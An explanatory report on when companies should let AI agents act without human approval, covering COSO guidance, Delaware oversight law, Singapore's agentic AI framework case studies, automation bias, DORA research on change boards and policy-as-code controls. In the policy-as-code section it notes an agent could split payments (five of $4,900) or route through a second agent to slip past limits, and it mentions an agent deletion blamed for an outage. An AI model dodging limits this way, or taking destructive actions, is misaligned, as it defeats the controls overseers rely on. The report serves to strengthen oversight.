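Under COSO's guidance, companies should re-evaluate risk before a significant change affects operations, including changes to business processes as well as to models, prompts and data. The guidance is not law, but it comes closer than the disclosure rules to requiring a review before a company removes a clerk's approval step.

COSO's most relevant example is an agent that reconciles accounts. The agent posts an entry by itself only if its confidence in a match is above a tested threshold, and it sends everything else to a person. To change the threshold, the company must get approval from more than one person, record the change and check a sample of later entries for accuracy. COSO also warns of "threshold creep", in which a company gradually automates too much. If the manufacturer followed this advice, no administrator could raise its agent's payment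 limit alone, though COSO leaves the company to choose the approvers.

COSO's guidance also applies to the months before the change. It defines a company as relying on AI when the company uses the AI's output as part of the evidence that a control works. In its example of reliance, AI matches accounting entries to documents and a manager approves them by looking only at the AI's result. If the control owner repeats the matching, at least for a sample, the company is not relying on the AI. A clerk who approves each invoice in ten seconds almost certainly isn't repeating the match. By COSO's definition, the manufacturer would therefore already be relying on the agent in March and should be keeping records of the agent's configuration, its model version and how the company resolved exceptions.

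### From 250 errors to a material problem

The manufacturer's volume rounds up to 50,000 invoices a year. If the agent could pay any invoice of up to $5,000 without approval and got 0.5% of them wrong, it would make 250 errors a year. If all 250 were $5,000 payments that the company never recovered, the loss would be $1.25 million. The real loss would be smaller, because the average invoice is about $2,500 and some suppliers would return the money.

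Suppose the company and its auditor treat $3 million as material. The finance manager calculates the $1.25 million, sees that it is well below that threshold and approves the change. The controller hears about it in a monthly meeting. The audit committee, the directors who oversee the accounts, normally hears about serious weaknesses in controls, and nobody has called this a weakness. AS 2201 does not require auditors to search for deficiencies less severe than a material weakness. The change can therefore go unreported to the board without anyone hiding it.

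The $1.25 million figure, however, assumes that errors are scattered, at one invoice in 200, and would not cover a fault that paid every invoice twice. For this reason, AS 2201 directs auditors to consider the total value of transactions exposed to a deficiency, which here could approach $120 million a year, as well as the errors that have occurred. A daily cap of $500,000 at the bank and a careful check the next morning would limit most such faults to about a day's payments. Without the cap and the check, the finance manager's calculation would be badly misleading.

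The same reasoning can mislead a company that makes several small changes. In this invented example, four departments remove human approval in the same year.

| Approval removed | Transactions a year | Limit on each | Error rate | Maximum exposure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Supplier invoices | 50,000 | $5,000 | 0.5% | $1.25 million |
| Customer refunds | 40,000 | $2,000 | 1% | $800,000 |
| Employee expenses | 30,000 | $1,000 | 1% | $300,000 |
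| Credits to distributors | 6,000 | $10,000 | 2% | $1.2 million |
| Total | | | | $3.55 million |

Each change is below $3 million, but their total is above it. The four are unlikely to all reach their maximum in the same year, so the total overstates the expected loss. However, if all four agents use the same vendor's model, one bad update could affect them all at once.

AS 2201 requires auditors to consider whether deficiencies that are minor individually together amount to a material weakness, especially when they affect the same account or the same part of the control system. But removing an approval step is a deficiency only if the remaining controls are inadequate. If each department concludes that its own controls are adequate, the auditor may have no deficiencies to consider together.

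### What directors must oversee

Many large US companies are incorporated in Delaware, so its courts largely decide what directors must oversee. Since the 1996 *Caremark* decision, directors have had a duty to make a good-faith effort to set up a system that reports important risks to them, and to monitor it. Akerman's *Operational AI Washing* applies this duty to AI and argues that later cases leave boards little room to be passive about business-critical risks.

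One of those cases is *Marchand v. Barnhill* (2019), about Blue Bell, an ice-cream maker whose contaminated products killed three people. Delaware's Supreme Court let a shareholder's claim go ahead because the complaint supported an inference that the board had no system for monitoring food safety. In a 2023 McDonald's case, the state's Court of Chancery extended the duty to officers, the executives who run a company. An officer's duty generally concerns their own area, so the manufacturer's finance director has more reason than an outside director to know which payments no longer need approval.

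Shareholders rarely win oversight claims against directors. The *Caremark* court called the claim "possibly the most difficult theory in corporation law" (quoted in *Duty of Oversight*, 2026). Directors are liable only if they acted in bad faith, which Skadden's *Delaware Court Reaffirms Deference to Directors* (2026) describes as a conscious dereliction of duty. A careless decision to let an agent pay invoices would not make them liable.

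In 2021, the court let a lawsuit against Boeing's directors over aircraft safety go ahead, and it ended in one of the largest settlements of its kind. In August 2026, the court dismissed a second lawsuit, filed after a panel called a door plug came off a Boeing jet at 15,000 feet in January 2024. Debevoise's *Delaware Court Dismisses Boeing Caremark Claims* (2026) concludes that regular reports of serious risks do not prove bad faith. The directors must have consciously ignored a warning that clearly pointed to illegality or impending damage to the company and was closely related to the harm that followed.

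Other recent claims have survived. In September 2025, the court refused to dismiss one involving the drug maker Teligent, according to Jenner & Block's *Delaware Court Denies Dismissal Of Caremark Oversight Claims In Teligent Case* (2026). Akin Gump's *Delaware Court of Chancery Rules Workplace Sexual Misconduct Oversight Failures Can Support* (2026) reports a ruling that directors and senior officers may face claims if they fail to respond in good faith to clear signs of sexual misconduct at work. An article on Columbia Law School's corporate law blog describes an $8 billion claim against Meta's directors and officers that went to trial in July 2025, perhaps the first such claim against a public company's director to do so.

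None of these cases was about an agent. Bongiorno, Perla and Lewis (2026) note in *How Del. Courts Will Likely Evaluate AI Oversight Claims* that by mid-May no Delaware court had decided a claim about a board's oversight of AI. Under the existing cases, a $1.25 million exposure from invoices would almost certainly not make the manufacturer's directors liable. The risk would be much greater if the company made ice cream and let an agent release each batch without approval from a food-safety inspector. A shareholder's lawyer would cite *Marchand* if the board had no way to hear about that change.

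The 2026 Boeing decision should reassure any directors who worry that they could later be accused of ignoring a warning in every report they receive. The law firm Wachtell Lipton (2026) concludes that liability is rare where board committees receive reports on the most critical risks, respond appropriately and keep a record of what they did.

### Should directors see every change?

There is a good case for telling the board each time a company removes human approval. The board delegated authority to people, and it may not have meant to delegate it to software. The four changes in the table also exceed $3 million together, which only someone who sees all four would notice. Managers who want a change are poor judges of whether directors need to hear about it. Reporting each change as one line in a quarterly list would take almost no work.

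A large company might remove 300 approval steps in a quarter. If directors spent two minutes on each, they would need ten hours, and they would probably become less attentive as they went, as Anthropic's testers did. Most directors know too little about accounts payable to improve on the finance director's decision. A board that has formally noted 300 changes may also feel it has reviewed them.

Alternatively, the board can set thresholds and delegate the rest. This is closer to the standard in Delaware law, since *Caremark* requires a working reporting system but does not require directors to make every decision. An article on the Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance draws a similar lesson from the Boeing case and recommends clear committee mandates and clear routes for raising problems. COSO suggests a committee of legal, compliance, IT and risk staff that is told about material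 changes to high-impact uses of AI and passes relevant information to the board.

Many companies may lack such a committee. Only about half the organisations in Ivanti's survey had any body that oversees AI, and that body could be a group of managers who never report to directors.

Thresholds are the better choice if the company applies them to the running total as well as to each change. Suppose the manufacturer's audit committee required a review whenever the combined exposure passed $2 million. The invoice and refund changes come to $2.05 million, so the second change would have triggered a review. Internal audit should track the total, because the finance team has an interest in keeping it low. The auditors should also compare the total with the actual settings a few times a year.

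A dollar threshold would miss the ice-cream inspector's approval, which costs little but protects lives. The board should therefore name a few approvals that no manager can remove without telling it, such as those that protect safety or meet a legal duty. When it next approves the delegation schedule, the board should also decide whether software may use delegated authority and who may grant it.

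## Singapore's framework for agents and the companies that apply it

Delegation schedules and accounting standards mostly assume that a person approves each transaction. IMDA's Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI is written for companies that must decide how much an agent may do without that approval. The first version appeared in January 2026. Version 1.5, published on 20 May after feedback from more than 60 companies, added case studies and advice on managing changes.

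The framework is voluntary. *Singapore Launches New Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026), from the country's digital ministry (MDDI), explains that it is for companies that build their own agents as well as those that buy them. The advice may soon change. CNA's *Singapore government running trials to understand how to implement AI agents responsibly* (2026) reports that the government is reviewing its frameworks because agents are becoming more autonomous.

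### Scoring an agent's risk

IMDA treats risk as a combination of how severe a failure would be and how likely it is. Severity depends on how much error the business can tolerate, whether the agent can reach sensitive data or outside systems, whether it can change things or only read them, and whether anyone can undo its actions. Likelihood rises with the agent's autonomy, the complexity of the task and the whole system, exposure to outside systems, and reliance on an outside supplier.

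The manufacturer's invoice agent scores high on severity as soon as it can submit payments, and clearing the approval box doesn't change any of the severity factors. Clearing the box should raise the likelihood score because it makes the agent more autonomous, but an assessor who uses only IMDA's list of risk factors could give the same score as before. IMDA's definition of autonomy includes human involvement, but the list covers only whether the agent plans its own work or follows a set procedure, and the invoice agent follows the same procedure before and after September. A company that uses the list should add human approval as a separate factor.

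IMDA also asks companies to decide whether they can accept the residual risk, the risk that remains after the safeguards. The clerk is one of those safeguards, so the manufacturer would have to make that decision again in September.

### Where a person should still approve

IMDA wants a person to approve actions that are irreversible, such as payments, high-stakes, such as editing sensitive data, or unusual, such as choosing a delivery route twice as long as the median. Users may also set their own limits.

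Read literally, this would require the clerk to approve every invoice. But one of IMDA's four levels of human involvement allows a payment limit like the manufacturer's. Removing human approval altogether is harder to justify under either passage. A checkpoint for unusual behaviour could make a limit safer. For example, the agent could pay small bills alone but stop at any invoice three times a supplier's normal amount.

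Approval requests should be short and make the risk clear, and for high-risk actions the approver may have to give a written reason. If no approver is available, IMDA's default is to block the action. At the manufacturer, a clerk's two-week holiday would then hold up about 1,900 payments, which could prompt someone to clear the approval box.

One of the case studies is Terminal 3, a Hong Kong data-privacy company that uses an agent to run its monthly payroll. Before each run, the human resources director issues a credential that lists the employee records the agent may use, the limits on expense claims and the ceiling for the total bank transfer. Secure hardware blocks anything outside those terms. The director doesn't have to approve each payment, but the agent's authority lasts for only one payroll cycle. If the manufacturer copied this, somebody would have to review the invoice agent's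 limits every month, even if nobody had proposed a change. The obvious risk is that the director renews the credential out of habit.

### Does more autonomy require a new review?

IMDA advises companies to introduce agents gradually and suggests controlling the rollout by who uses the agent, which tools it has and which systems it can reach. It does not suggest controlling the rollout by the level of human approval, so a company could finish its rollout with all approval steps still in place and decide separately whether to remove them.

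That removal falls under change management, for which version 1.5 has two short recommendations. The first is to define triggers for a change review. IMDA's examples are technical changes (a new model or modified tools), changes in the business environment, poor or abnormal performance, and new regulations. The second is to sort changes by risk.

| Class of change | IMDA's examples | Suggested response |
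|---|---|---|
| Minor | Refining a prompt | Lighter review |
| Material | Updating the model, adjusting autonomy | May require a full governance review |
| Critical | Changes that affect high-stakes decisions | May require an immediate new risk assessment |

An increase in autonomy probably calls for a new review, but the word "may" leaves that choice to the company, and the list of triggers doesn't include adjusting autonomy. If a company copied only the triggers into its policy, the finance team could uncheck the box without triggering a review.

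IMDA does not name a body to carry out the review or specify that it must finish before the change takes effect. In its example of how a company might divide responsibilities, senior leaders define what agents are permitted to do, while product teams handle feature controls and phased rollouts. Unchecking the approval box could fall under either role, and a product team that wants the change will naturally call it a feature control.

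In PwC Singapore's case study of an agent that drafts internal reports, a named owner remains accountable for ensuring appropriate human oversight. A technology risk team advises on controls, and the developers handle updates through the firm's usual change process. Under this arrangement, an administrator could not remove the invoice agent's approval step alone, because the manager who owned the agent would have to defend the change to the risk team. PwC does not explain who has the final say when the owner and the risk team disagree.

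### Dayos sorts its tickets into three tiers

Dayos, a Singapore company that sells automation for back-office software, replaced its own IT ticketing system with an agent. The agent reads every internal IT request and either resolves it or passes it to a person. Before launch, according to IMDA, Dayos scored each type of ticket on how bad a mistake would be, whether anyone could undo it, and whether a person could realistically review each step.

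| Tier | Share of tickets | Examples | Who acts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 60% | Password resets, access requests, status enquiries | The agent, without an engineer |
| 2 | 30% | Updates to the chart of accounts, failed connections between systems | The agent proposes a fix and an engineer must approve it |
| 3 | 10% | Releases of live software, security changes, changes to permissions | People only |

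In Tier 1, the agent proposes a solution and the employee who sent the ticket accepts it or objects. This is a weak approval step because the employee wants the request granted. The main check is a later audit, in which a reviewer examines a sample of the agent's reasoning and confidence scores "biweekly", presumably every two weeks. A mistake could go uncorrected for two weeks, or longer if the sample misses it. Dayos accepts this risk because it considers every Tier 1 action reversible.

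That is true of a status enquiry but doubtful for an access request. Dayos can withdraw access from someone who should never have had it, but it can't recover files they have already copied. The boundary between tiers is also unclear, because granting access usually means changing somebody's permissions, which belongs in Tier 3.

Dayos plans to reconsider Tier 3 as safeguards improve and are proven in real use. Its examples are agents that check one another's work and real-time monitoring for unusual behaviour. The company would then consider whether the agent could handle specific Tier 3 actions within limits. Considering each action separately is sensible, but Dayos has not published a test that the safeguards must pass or named anyone who will decide.

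It also doesn't discuss moving a type of ticket from Tier 2 to Tier 1, which would remove an engineer's approval. If engineers approved 500 of the agent's fixes in a row, somebody would surely suggest it. A real strength of the scoring method is that it rates the ticket, not the agent, so a good record alone gives no reason to drop the approval. Stability Solutions, another company in the framework, is vaguer about when to remove a human check. Its employees vet outsiders' messages before they reach its public-facing agent, and it expects this to become unnecessary as the agent gets safer and more reliable, but it gives no measure of either.

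Dayos reports a 45-day changeover and savings of $121,000 a year in licence fees, but not how often the agent was wrong, what the audits found or how often engineers rejected a fix. In a press release for finance chiefs, Dayos (2026) used the case study to promote the platform behind the agent, which starts at $60,000 a year. In another release, for technology chiefs, Dayos (2026) said that the framework defines what qualifies as agentic, although IMDA writes that there is no consensus on a definition.

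The automation figures have also changed. In the framework, Tier 1 makes up 60% of all tickets and is fully automated. In June, Dayos (2026) advertised that the agent resolved "60% of Tier 1 tickets" by itself, which, taken literally, would be only 36% of all tickets. The difference may just be careless copywriting, but a company needs the right figure to judge how much work an agent can safely do alone.

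### GovTech widens access and OCBC keeps to drafting

GovTech, the agency that builds the Singapore government's digital services, at first gave coding agents only to its own developers. They got Windsurf and GitHub Copilot's agent mode in October 2025 and Claude Code in April 2026. During the first phase, developers could use the agents only on lower-risk systems and could not connect them to outside tools. Meanwhile, GovTech began building central logging and had testers attack its safeguards. The second phase, which was just beginning in May, extends the agents to developers in other agencies and then to contractors, and gradually adds approved tools.

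The first phase also led GovTech to reduce the number of approvals. To spare developers constant requests, it let them choose a sandbox, a closed-off environment where the agent can run some commands without asking. This is a good way to remove an approval step because a technical barrier replaces the person and GovTech was already monitoring the rollout. GovTech does not say who agreed to the change, and it publishes no figures on incidents or faulty code before or after it.

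Perhaps few agencies have got this far. GovInsider's *Governments spent years classifying data. Now they need to classify codes too* reports that most Singapore agencies are still experimenting with coding assistants, the second of five levels of automation. GovTech is building a register of the government's agents and the officers responsible for them, according to AsiaOne's *Who answers for AI agents?* (2026). A reviewer could at least use the register to find out whom to ask about a missing approval step.

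OCBC, a Singapore bank, gives its agent less freedom. Its private-banking arm, Bank of Singapore, uses the agent to draft source-of-wealth reports, which explain where a client's money came from. In IMDA's account, the agent performs narrow tasks such as extracting figures, starts only when a set workflow triggers it, and makes no decisions. Relationship managers revise each draft, and an internal team then assesses it. Bank of Singapore (2025) says that writing a report now takes an hour instead of ten days and that accuracy has improved substantially, but it gives no error rates.

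Human approval can become a weaker check even when an agent only writes drafts. A manager who spends an hour on a finished draft, instead of ten days with the client's documents, may not know the documents well enough to notice what the agent left out.

Elsewhere, OCBC (2026) writes that the agent "independently initiates" tasks, which IMDA's account seems to rule out. Both could be true if a workflow starts the agent and the agent then starts the smaller tasks itself. OCBC's *Driving customer centricity through AI, Digital and Data* adds that the agent continually refines its behaviour using past inputs, so its behaviour might change between reviews without anyone changing its settings.

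In July 2026, OCBC launched HELIOS, a larger platform that gathers information on wealthy prospects before a manager approaches them and suggests which ones to pursue. People still make the final judgement, so OCBC has not removed an approval step. But agents now do more of the work that informs each judgement, and OCBC's announcement does not mention a new review of how much the approvers depend on them.

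The law firm Rajah & Tann, whose technology head contributed to version 1.5, suggests in *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI Updated with Case Studies* that businesses use the cases as benchmarks. Businesses can compare procedures but not outcomes, because Dayos, GovTech and OCBC don't report how often their agents make mistakes or how often people overrule them. GovTech and OCBC also introduced their agents before the framework existed, so their experience isn't evidence that following it works.

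### Automation bias and its warning signs

Automation bias is the tendency to trust an automated system too much, especially when it has been reliable in the past. A better agent can make this bias worse, because a clerk who finds a mistake in every tenth invoice has a reason to keep looking, while one who finds a mistake a month may stop. Amazon's answer is to use human approval sparingly. IMDA also wants approval only at selected points, but puts more weight on checking that the approvers are still paying attention.

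IMDA suggests that companies track two warning signs. A low override rate, meaning that people seldom reject or modify what the agent proposes, may indicate rubber-stamping. A very short response time may indicate fatigue or too much trust in the agent. IMDA sets no threshold for either. It also recommends looking for reviewers whose decisions differ sharply from their colleagues', but the manufacturer has only one reviewing clerk, so it cannot make this comparison.

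Because simple cases need only a few seconds, the spread of response times is more informative than the average. If the clerk spends ten seconds on an invoice that matches its order exactly and the same time on one with no order, something is wrong. Setting a minimum time may only teach the clerk to wait before clicking.

### Two clerks with the same override rate

If the clerk stops five of every 1,000 payments, the override rate is 0.5%. If the clerk never rejects a correct payment, this rate equals the agent's error rate multiplied by the share of errors the clerk catches, so very different combinations of the two can produce the same override rate.

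| Per 1,000 payments | Good agent, careful clerk | Poor agent, inattentive clerk |
|---|---|---|
| Agent's errors | 5 | 50 |
| Share the clerk catches | 100% | 10% |
| Payments the clerk stops | 5 | 5 |
| Wrong payments that go out | 0 | 45 |
| Wrong payments without the clerk | 5 | 50 |

The company can tell the two apart by planting errors, as Anthropic did when it tested people approving a coding agent's commands. Over a month, the company slips 20 faulty invoices into the clerk's queue and makes sure the bank will not pay them. The careful clerk catches all or nearly all of them, and the inattentive clerk catches about two. The company then estimates the agent's errors by dividing the clerk's genuine overrides by the catch rate. For the inattentive clerk, that is 5 divided by 0.1, or 50 errors per 1,000.

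Twenty planted errors are enough to separate these two clerks but not to measure the agent precisely. Two catches out of 20 are consistent with a true catch rate from about 1% to 32%. The planted invoices also have to resemble real mistakes, such as a duplicate with a new number or a price that is slightly too high. If all of them are obvious, the test will overstate how well the clerk catches errors. A clerk who has heard about the test may be more careful while it lasts, which is a reason to plant a few errors all the time.

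Alternatively, someone else can compare 200 approved payments with the original orders. They should find no errors if the careful clerk approved the payments, and about nine if the inattentive one did.

### Using the result to decide about approval

When the finance team asks in September to remove approval, its best evidence will be that the clerk almost never disagreed with the agent over six months. The company should therefore test the clerk before relying on that record.

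In the table, each clerk stops five errors per 1,000 payments, so removing either one lets the same number of extra errors through. At 4,000 invoices a month and $2,500 each, those errors would cost the company $50,000 a month before any recovery. Checking each invoice for ten seconds takes about 11 hours of the clerk's time a month. On these figures, even the inattentive clerk is worth keeping unless the company recovers nearly all the money or an automated check can catch the same errors.

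If the agent is good and the clerk is careful, the company's next step could reasonably be to try automatic matching rules and let the agent pay small invoices alone. If the agent is poor and the clerk is inattentive, the company is already sending out up to $450,000 a month in wrong payments and should fix that before it discusses approval.

The agent also needs new tests. The checks IMDA recommends before deployment include whether an agent asks for human approval when it should. The invoice agent may have passed in March, but that test did not show how it performs when it no longer has to ask. The company should run it again on old invoices with known errors, with the approval step off and only the automatic limits to stop a bad payment.

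IMDA published a starter kit for this kind of testing in October. The Straits Times' *Singapore launches new tool kit to help firms test AI agents* reports that the kit covers the agent's final result, the tools it used, whether it kept to its permissions and whether the safeguards worked. A company without the skills to do this testing can hire one of the first five firms accredited under a new Singapore scheme. AsiaOne's *No single safeguard is sufficient* (2026) notes that accreditation lasts a year and covers only specific kinds of testing, so the manufacturer should ask whether a firm's accreditation includes testing agents that make payments.

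## Do review boards make changes safer?

Singapore's framework suggests that a company may need a full governance review when it gives an agent more autonomy. The main objection is that outside reviewers slow a team down without preventing failures. The best-known evidence comes from DORA (DevOps Research and Assessment), a research programme on software teams that now belongs to Google Cloud. It is unrelated to the EU law on financial firms' resilience that is also called DORA.

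### What DORA found about outside approval

DORA rates teams on two measures of speed and two of stability. The speed measures are how often a team releases software and how long finished code takes to reach production. The stability measures are the share of changes that damage the service and need a fix (the change fail rate) and the time it takes to restore service afterwards.

Findings on outside approval date back to the 2014 State of DevOps report and became widely known through *Accelerate*, a 2018 book by Nicole Forsgren, Jez Humble and Gene Kim. The book drew on surveys from 2014 to 2017, which received more than 23,000 responses according to a set of reader's notes, *Accelerate software delivery performance*. Its main result on approval, quoted in Octopus Deploy's *Change Advisory Boards Don't Work*, was that teams that needed approval from a manager or change advisory board delivered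 more slowly and took longer to recover from failures, while their change fail rate was no better or worse. Critics of boards seldom mention that the researchers found no correlation between requiring approval only for high-risk changes and delivery performance, a result quoted in *Book thoughts and notes accelerate*.

DORA's *Accelerate State of DevOps 2019* surveyed almost 1,000 people and asked about formal approval of significant changes by a board or senior manager. Respondents whose organisations had such a process were 2.6 times more likely to be in the lowest-performing group, and the report found no evidence that their change fail rate was lower. Respondents who understood the approval process and expected a timely answer were 1.8 times more likely to be in the top group, so a company can gain something just by explaining its existing process better.

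| Measure | Top group | Lowest group |
|---|---|---|
| Releases | Several a day | Between monthly and every six months |
| Finished code to production | Under a day | One to six months |
| Restoring service | Under an hour | A week to a month |
| Change fail rate | 0–15% | 46–60% |

These groups combine speed with stability, so the figure of 2.6 does not mean that teams with boards had 2.6 times as many failures. The absolute difference is also smaller than the ratio may suggest, because only 12% of respondents were in the lowest group. If half of all respondents had formal approval, about 17% of that half would have been in the lowest group, compared with 7% of the other half.

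According to DORA, waiting for approval makes teams save up their changes. A team that goes to the board every two weeks may release 20 changes together, and if something breaks, any of the 20 could be the cause. The 2019 data supported this explanation. *Streamlining change approval*, DORA's standing advice, recommends that a colleague review each change during development and that automated tests catch as many faults as possible. This keeps human approval but moves it into the development process.

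### How much weight the findings can bear

These are survey correlations, and the cause could run the other way. DORA observes that organisations often add approvals after release problems, so some boards probably exist because a team was already failing. Organisations with more than 5,000 employees also performed worse in general. DORA attributes this partly to heavy processes, but also to systems so tightly connected that a change to one disturbs the others.

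DORA advertised the survey through mailing lists and social media and asked people to pass it on, so the sample was not random. It mostly reached people who already knew about DevOps, a set of practices for releasing software often and with much automation, and many of them may already have disliked boards. Respondents also reported their own failure rates. The link between change approval and delivery performance was statistically significant at the usual 5% level, while most of the links in DORA's model met a much stricter threshold.

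The 2019 report also says that earlier research found heavy approval "negatively correlated with change failure rates". Read literally, this means that heavy approval was associated with fewer failures. The wording is probably a mistake, because the next paragraph reports no evidence for such an effect and calls this consistent with earlier research.

For the invoice workflow, the bigger limitation is that DORA studied outside approval of software releases, and did so before companies had AI agents. The manufacturer's September change is a one-time grant of authority for existing software to pay people, not a software release. Neither of the closest comparisons in DORA's research shows that approval made changes safer. Approval only for high-risk changes had no correlation with delivery performance, and formal approval of significant changes was associated with worse performance.

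### A million changes at financial firms

In *Implementing technology change*, the UK's Financial Conduct Authority (FCA) analysed records from a sample of financial firms, covering more than a million changes they made to live systems in 2019. Overall, 1.6% of changes caused an incident. The rate was 3.8% among the nearly 68,000 changes that firms classed as major, even though these generally received more scrutiny.

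In the FCA's figures, change advisory boards approved over 90% of the major changes they reviewed, and at some firms the board rejected none all year. The FCA reasonably questions whether such boards provide any assurance, but these figures don't show whether they do. Major changes are riskier than others, so their failure rate might have been even higher without a board. Approval rates would also be high if teams corrected weak proposals before submitting them.

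Emergency changes, which go through a faster and lighter process, caused new incidents 1.5% of the time, slightly less often than changes in general. This is weak evidence against heavy review because the low rate may reflect how firms count incidents. The FCA suggests that an incident may already have been open for the problem the change was meant to fix, so a failed fix might not have been recorded as a new one.

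Other results favour governance of some kind. Firms whose governance arrangements had been in place for more than a year had proportionally fewer incidents than firms with newer ones. *The New Change Management*, from the research firm Forrester, found that effective change management is strongly correlated with system availability, but that sending every change to a board is not correlated with availability or the change failure rate. The first finding is slightly circular, since people tend to call a process effective when their systems stay up. The second agrees with DORA's finding on failures and suggests that a board adds little by examining every change. The effect of examining only the important changes is less clear, since DORA's own results on that point differ.

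### What DORA found once teams used AI

The later DORA reports cover AI that helps people write software. For *DORA 2025 State of AI-assisted Software Development Report*, DeBellis, Storer and colleagues (2025) surveyed nearly 5,000 technology professionals and collected more than 100 hours of interviews and other qualitative material. Teams that used more AI delivered more software, although DORA's lead, Nathen Harvey, told TechTarget that this was "not a huge improvement". Their delivery was also less stable. Google Cloud (2025) says the growing number of changes causes this instability where a team lacks strong automated tests, good version control and fast feedback.

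Both sides can use this result. Opponents of boards can point out that the missing controls are automated, and that a committee can't keep up with the extra changes. Supporters can reply that AI has made changes both more numerous and less reliable, so this is a poor time to remove checks. DORA's *2025 State of AI-assisted Software Development* (2025) reports that 30% of respondents to the same survey had little or no trust in AI-generated code.

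By June 2026, DORA was warning that testing and change approval become bottlenecks when developers produce code much faster, and that companies need to expand both in advance. Its report on the returns from AI, summarised in @IT's *「生成AIは失敗だった？」* (2026), also warns that developers will spend more time checking what AI wrote. In the conference talk *AI is an Amplifier*, Harvey (2026) argues that engineering leaders must get past bottlenecks such as code review, which is close to the peer review DORA recommended in 2019. None of this research measured what happens when a company lets an agent act without approval.

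### Can meetings govern hundreds of agents?

Companies that sell cloud services and deployment software often conclude that review boards and documents are the wrong tools for governing agents. They argue that because an agent chooses its own steps, a board that approves its design learns little about how it will behave. *The CASE Framework* (Telukunta, Lilis and Baron, 2026) adds that people's capacity to supervise is fixed, while the range of things agents might do grows with every new agent and tool.

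If a company runs 300 agents and changes each one's prompts, tools or settings 20 times a month, a board that spends five minutes on each change needs 500 hours a month. Teams will bypass such a board. *Why Change Management Matters to Market Stability*, by DTCC, the company that settles most US share trades, warns that too much friction can push work outside formal controls. AWS heard similar accounts from executives whose teams had stopped asking for approval.

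The people who make this argument often have a commercial interest in it. Google Cloud, which runs DORA, sells the platforms on which companies would automate their controls, and Octopus Deploy sells software for releasing changes. Both will sell more if their customers replace meetings with technology. The arithmetic is still right, so the better reply is about what the board is asked to do.

Reviews of authority happen much less often than reviews of changes. Suppose each of the 300 agents asks for wider authority once a year. A board that meets every two weeks would have about 12 requests per meeting. If two-thirds are low-risk and a named manager can decide them, the board is left with four, which is a normal agenda.

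A platform can automatically block every payment above $5,000, but somebody still has to decide whether the limit should be $5,000 or $50,000, and whether the agent should pay anyone at all. DORA still recommends using change advisory boards to coordinate teams, improve the process, and weigh in on decisions that need agreement at higher levels, such as trading business risk against speed. Removing the invoice agent's approval step is a decision of that kind.

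In *ICT Change Management under the Digital Operational Resilience Act (DORA)*, Malta's financial regulator, the MFSA, encourages firms to have their management body explicitly approve the scope, budget and risk tolerance of material technology changes, such as moving to a new payment system. The people who approve the change should be separate from those who carry it out.

### Policy as code

The most developed alternative to meetings is policy as code, in which a company writes its rules so that the platform enforces them automatically on every action. Podala Narasimha (2026), in *Containing the Autonomous Operator*, describes how this would work for agents that manage servers. Adapted to the invoice agent, it has five steps:

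1. The agent proposes a payment, with the supplier, the amount and the order number.
2. A gateway between the agent and the bank connection confirms which agent is asking and on whose behalf, and passes the details to a policy engine.
3. The engine compares them with the written rules and answers that the payment can go ahead, must wait for a person, or is forbidden.
4. The gateway carries out the answer and records it. If a person has to approve, the approval covers that exact payment and expires, so the agent can't use it for another.
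5. The bank applies the most important limits again, in case somebody gets around the gateway.

The engine checks the details of an action because the type alone reveals too little. Restarting one server and shutting down all of them may use the same tool with a different number, just as a $50 payment and a $500,000 payment use the same bank connection.

*A Five-Plane Reference Architecture for Runtime Governance of Production AI Agents* (Tallam, 2026) describes gaps in existing policy engines. Most evaluate each request separately and keep no record of earlier ones. If the limit is $5,000, an agent could make five payments of $4,900 to the same supplier in an hour, and each would pass. Another system has to keep the running total. The engines also tend to receive information about only the last program in a chain. When one agent asks a second to make a payment, the engine may check only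 the second agent's rights, even if the first has none.

Tallam also complains that these engines can answer only yes or no. This seems too strong, because Podala Narasimha's sample rules for one of them return both whether the action is allowed and whether a person must approve it. Tallam, who works for the AI company Kamiwaza, proposes a more elaborate system. Its core made decisions within millionths of a second and kept tamper-evident records as designed, but Tallam has not tested the full system with live agents.

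Podala Narasimha acknowledges that no engine can judge whether a permitted action is wise. If a supplier sends a correct-looking invoice for valves that arrived broken, the payment may satisfy every rule. Podala Narasimha leaves such judgements to human approvers, and accepts that they cause delay and get tired.

Someone also has to check that the code matches the decision behind it. Podala Narasimha's own paper has a small mismatch. A table allows agents to restart software automatically in a development environment, but the sample rules, as written, would block this. The mistake is on the safe side, and the rules are only illustrations. The opposite mistake would let an agent do something the board had forbidden, and the log would record the action as permitted.

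### Different rules for test and live systems

A company can also vary an agent's autonomy depending on where the agent works. Podala Narasimha uses three environments: development, where engineers build things; staging, a test copy of the live system; and production, the live system itself.

| Action | Development | Staging | Production |
|---|---|---|---|
| Read information | Automatic | Automatic | Automatic |
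| Propose a change | Automatic | Automatic | Automatic, but a person reviews the proposal |
| Make a change | Automatic | Automatic, with notice to people | Needs approval |
| Delete something | Needs approval | Needs approval | Forbidden |

This would have stopped the deletion that reportedly caused Amazon's December outage, whether or not the engineer had approved it. It also gives companies somewhere to test the agent, and most can set it up quickly because they already separate these environments.

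The table is less useful to a company that wants to remove approval in production, because it never removes approval there. Changing the entry "needs approval" to "automatic" would repeat the manufacturer's September decision, and the framework does not explain when that would be justified. Dayos instead sorts its tickets by type and risk, which suits office work better. Payments can't be realistically rehearsed, because a test bank account can't show how suppliers would react to a wrong payment. Podala Narasimha reports no measurements and leaves the experiments to future work.

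### Promotion on evidence

Three proposals tie an agent's autonomy to evidence about it. They differ mainly in what they count as evidence.

*CAGE-1* (Sure, 2026) examines the controls around an agent. An agent at Level 0 works only in a closed test environment. At Level 1 it can find and summarise information, and at Level 2 it prepares actions that a person must approve. At Level 3 it carries out limited actions by itself, and at Level 4 it runs approved workflows with continuous monitoring and regular reviews. Evaluators score the agent in 12 areas, including authority, tool safety and behaviour when something fails. For the riskiest areas, they should confirm that the platform enforces the controls during operation, because a written policy alone is not enough.

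The manufacturer's agent would move from Level 2 to Level 3 in September, which would clearly trigger a review because Sure calls for a formal evaluation of high-risk agents at Levels 3 and 4. The evaluators would try to make the agent do something wrong, for example by asking it to pay $75,000 when payments above $50,000 need a finance manager's approval. The platform should hold the payment, record why, and release it only after the manager approves.

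The CASE framework from Telukunta and colleagues bases an agent's autonomy on its record instead. Autonomy, they write, should be "earned against a measured error budget rather than granted by approval memo". An error budget, an idea borrowed from site reliability engineering (the discipline of running large online services), is the number of errors a company decides it can accept in a period. While plenty of the budget remains, the agent can take on more. As it runs out, people approve more of the agent's actions, and when none remains, all expansion stops.

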